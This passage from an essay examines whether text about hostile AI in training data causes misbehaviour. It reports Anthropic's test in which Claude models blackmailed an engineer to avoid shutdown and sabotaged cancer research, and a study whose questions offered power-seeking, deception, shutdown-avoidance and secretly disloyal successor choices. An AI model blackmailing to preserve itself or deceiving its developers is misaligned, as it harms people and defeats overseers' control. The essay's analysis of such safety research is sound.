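The researchers then gave each model 4,174 questions. Each question described a situation and offered two actions, one of which would help an AI gain power, deceive people or avoid being shut down. One question came from the passage in "AI 2027" where Agent-4 works on its successor. The model had to choose between making its own successor follow the developers' goals and secretly making it loyal to the model's own values. Each model's score was the percentage of questions on which it chose the bad action.

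| What the model read about AI | Bad choices, main questions | Bad choices, held-back questions | Main questions after later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Almost nothing | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Ordinary text plus bad AI behaviour | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Ordinary text plus good AI behaviour | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The fall from 45 to 9 per cent is striking, but the extra documents came close to teaching the model the answers. For each main question, the model had read an average of about 2,800 documents in which an AI faced a similar situation and did the right thing. Tice and colleagues anticipated this problem and held back 1,503 questions for which they produced no documents. The fall on those questions was almost as large, so the model had learned more than a list of answers. However, the held-back questions had the same form as the main ones and dealt with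 similar dangers.

The effect of bad examples is harder to interpret. They raised the score by only six points on the main questions and not at all on the others. A model that guessed would score 50 per cent, so the ordinary model's 45 per cent looks more like guessing than hostility. But the model trained on almost no text about AI scored 31 per cent, which suggests ordinary text about AI does some harm.

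The last column shows the results after all four models went through the same later training, which taught them to hold conversations and refuse harmful requests. The researchers also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model with good examples still led the ordinary one by 25 points. Oddly, the model with bad examples also ended up better than the ordinary one, perhaps because training can more easily correct behaviour that a model has already learned to recognise. But the order in which a model reads its training material seems to matter a good deal. When the researchers added bad examples only at the very end of the first stage, the model made bad choices on 73 per cent of the main questions, and still on 43 per cent after the later training.

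Training on good examples also gave no lasting protection. When the researchers trained the models further on harmful medical advice, all four began giving alarming answers on unrelated subjects.

#### How much of this is about fiction?

The study cannot show how much of the difference between 45 and 31 per cent is due to novels or films. AI models wrote all the extra documents, which imitated research papers, news articles, lectures and textbooks as well as science fiction and film summaries. The filter removed any page that mentioned HAL 9000 or Skynet, but also any page that mentioned OpenAI, and it removed a news report on a public meeting about the ethics of military AI.

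In one side experiment, Tice and colleagues did use fiction. They added kind machines to public-domain books, giving Huckleberry Finn, for example, a loyal AI companion. These stories worked much less well than the documents about specific dilemmas. The researchers suggest that most of the words in a story go to scenery and plot, or that models this small can't apply a lesson from Huckleberry Finn's journey to a decision about their own successor. Novels about murderous computers also contain scenery, so they too may teach a model less than their plots would lead us to expect.

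The models only picked a letter, A or B, which is very different from carrying out a plan. They were also far smaller than commercial systems, and the researchers had the resources to train each version only once.

### Anthropic's explanation

In a 2025 Anthropic test, AI models handling a fictional company's email could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that its model Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96 per cent of trials.

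In May 2026 Anthropic said it thought Claude's blackmail threats were caused by "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation," in a post on X quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. The Next Web (2026) recast this text as Reddit threads about Skynet and fan fiction about HAL, and wrote that Claude had simply done what AI does in those stories.

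The company's longer technical post, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), is more careful. It considers three explanations: the safety training accidentally rewarded such behaviour, the model learned it while training for other skills, or the safety training had a gap. Kutasov and colleagues favour the third. The safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations, so it gave the model little guidance for tasks in which it acts by itself, such as sending emails. They think that without guidance, the model treats the test as the opening of a dramatic story and continues it as an AI in such a story would. They say it "most likely" learned this from science fiction.

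Part of their evidence comes from a related test about sabotaging cancer research, in which Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This shows that the good behaviour was partly tied to the character called Claude, but not where the bad behaviour came from, because a model could have learned to misbehave under another name from almost anything.

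The other evidence comes from the remedy, for which the researchers used a model to write stories about an AI that acts on Claude's "constitution", Anthropic's written principles for the model. Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026) describes the stories as a way of training Claude to reason about values in situations nobody foresaw. The stories weren't about blackmail, but training on them made blackmail and similar behaviour less common. With a larger collection of stories and documents about the principles, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. The improvement lasted through later training.

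Conversations in which an AI gives a user thoughtful advice about a moral dilemma were a more efficient remedy than fiction, however. Training a model on thousands of examples of an AI refusing to misbehave reduced its average rate of misconduct across three tests only from 22 to 15 per cent, while a much smaller set of the advice conversations reduced it almost to zero. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that a model needs to learn the reasons for good behaviour as well as the behaviour. Stories may help for the same reason, since a narrator can explain what a character is thinking.

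### Three objections

Anthropic designed the test, trained the model and interpreted the results, and it profits if people trust Claude. It reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test. But according to the technical post, Haiku 4.5 was trained on similar scenarios, and later models' training data may have included some of the wide coverage of the test. The company acknowledges that its methods can't rule out harmful behaviour in other situations. The study by Tice and colleagues, none of whom lists Anthropic as an affiliation, offers some outside support for the general idea that text about AI affects how a model behaves, but not for the specific claim about blackmail.

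Another objection is that the design of the test may explain the blackmail without any influence from fiction. In a blog post, the programmer Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team as saying that the exercise was meant to produce results "visceral enough to land with people" and to give the team something to describe to policymakers. The scenario therefore contained a goal, a threat and a secret the model could use. In a reasoning sample that Anthropic published, the model starts from its assigned goal of serving American interests, reasons that it can't serve them if it is shut down, and concludes that it should use the engineer's affair against him. A model could reason this way without having read stories about evil machines.

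In *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition*, AI safety researcher Simon Lermen accepts that models imitate characters in their training text, but thinks the company's evidence doesn't show that text about evil AI in particular caused its model's blackmail. The discussion below his post includes two other explanations. The model may have imitated human blackmailers, such as an employee about to lose his job, or later training may have given it a weak tendency to seek power. In either case, training on many admirable stories could have outweighed the original cause, so an improvement after that training doesn't prove that stories about evil AI were responsible.

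The third objection is about blame. Lermen says that Anthropic never explicitly accused novelists or critics of AI, but that many people understood it that way and the company didn't correct them. He argues that if frightening text did produce a dangerous machine, the developer that chose to train on it would be responsible, since most of the writers didn't know anyone would use their work this way. He is right, and the company's own explanation supports him, because the developer is responsible for a gap in its safety training. But the causal claim can be convenient for the company and still be true, so this objection doesn't count against it.

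Lermen also doubts that any of this matters for superintelligence, which could work out that power is useful for almost any goal. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic thinks the problem may instead become far worse once models regard themselves as superhuman, because text about superhuman AI appears to be even more negative. Both could be right, since a very intelligent machine could see the advantages of controlling missiles without having read *Colossus*, but what it had read might still affect the purpose it used them for.

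### What would settle it

Researchers could train several copies of a capable model, leave out a different kind of text each time, and give every copy the same later training. They could then run the blackmail test on each copy. They could also give the full model a dull version of the test, with the same goal, threat and secret buried in routine paperwork. The explanations predict different results:

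| Main cause of the blackmail | Without text about hostile AI | Without stories of human blackmail | Dull version of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text about hostile AI | Much less blackmail | Little change | Probably less |
| Stories about people under pressure | Little change | Much less blackmail | Probably less |
| Reasoning from the goal and the threat | Little change | Little change | Little change |

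The causes may well combine, in which case every column would show a modest fall. Researchers could check whether later training was responsible by testing each copy before and after it. To find out whether fiction in particular matters, they would need one more copy, trained without novels, film summaries and fan pages but with factual articles about AI risk.

Cost is the main obstacle. Tice and colleagues estimate that each of their models cost about $35,000 to train, but those models are too small to manage an email account. Capable models cost far more, and the companies that own them seldom let outsiders see the training data. For now, it seems likely that text about AI has some influence on how models behave, but it is quite uncertain whether such text caused the blackmail.

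### Should writers write differently?

Hardly any writer could make a measurable difference by making the AI in a story kinder. A novel of 100,000 words is roughly 130,000 tokens, the words and parts of words that a model processes. Tice and colleagues added more than 5 billion tokens about badly behaved AI, as much text as in about 40,000 novels, and the score on the main questions rose by six points. A tenth as much text had a larger effect when it came at the end of the first stage of training, but the developer decides what comes at the end. A famous film has more influence than its script alone, because people post many reviews, jokes and arguments about it online.

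Developers can do far more than novelists to protect future models, and more easily. They can leave *The Terminator* out of the training data, as Lermen cautiously recommends for stories about psychotic machines, or generate thousands of better examples, as Anthropic did. In the 2026 experiment, adding good examples worked better than removing text about AI. A novelist who dropped a warning to protect future models would deprive human readers of it and do almost nothing for the models.

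Writers who would like to help anyway can learn from the documents that worked best. Many of them describe an AI that considers doing something harmful, sees what it would gain, and decides against it for reasons the text explains. Lermen suspects that many hopeful stories will be naive, because a realistic good future with AI is hard to imagine, as the students in Budapest also found. A story about temptation is easier to write because it needs to show only one good decision. For example, HAL could still overhear the astronauts planning to disconnect him and work out how to kill them, but then tell them what he had heard and why he was going to let them do it.
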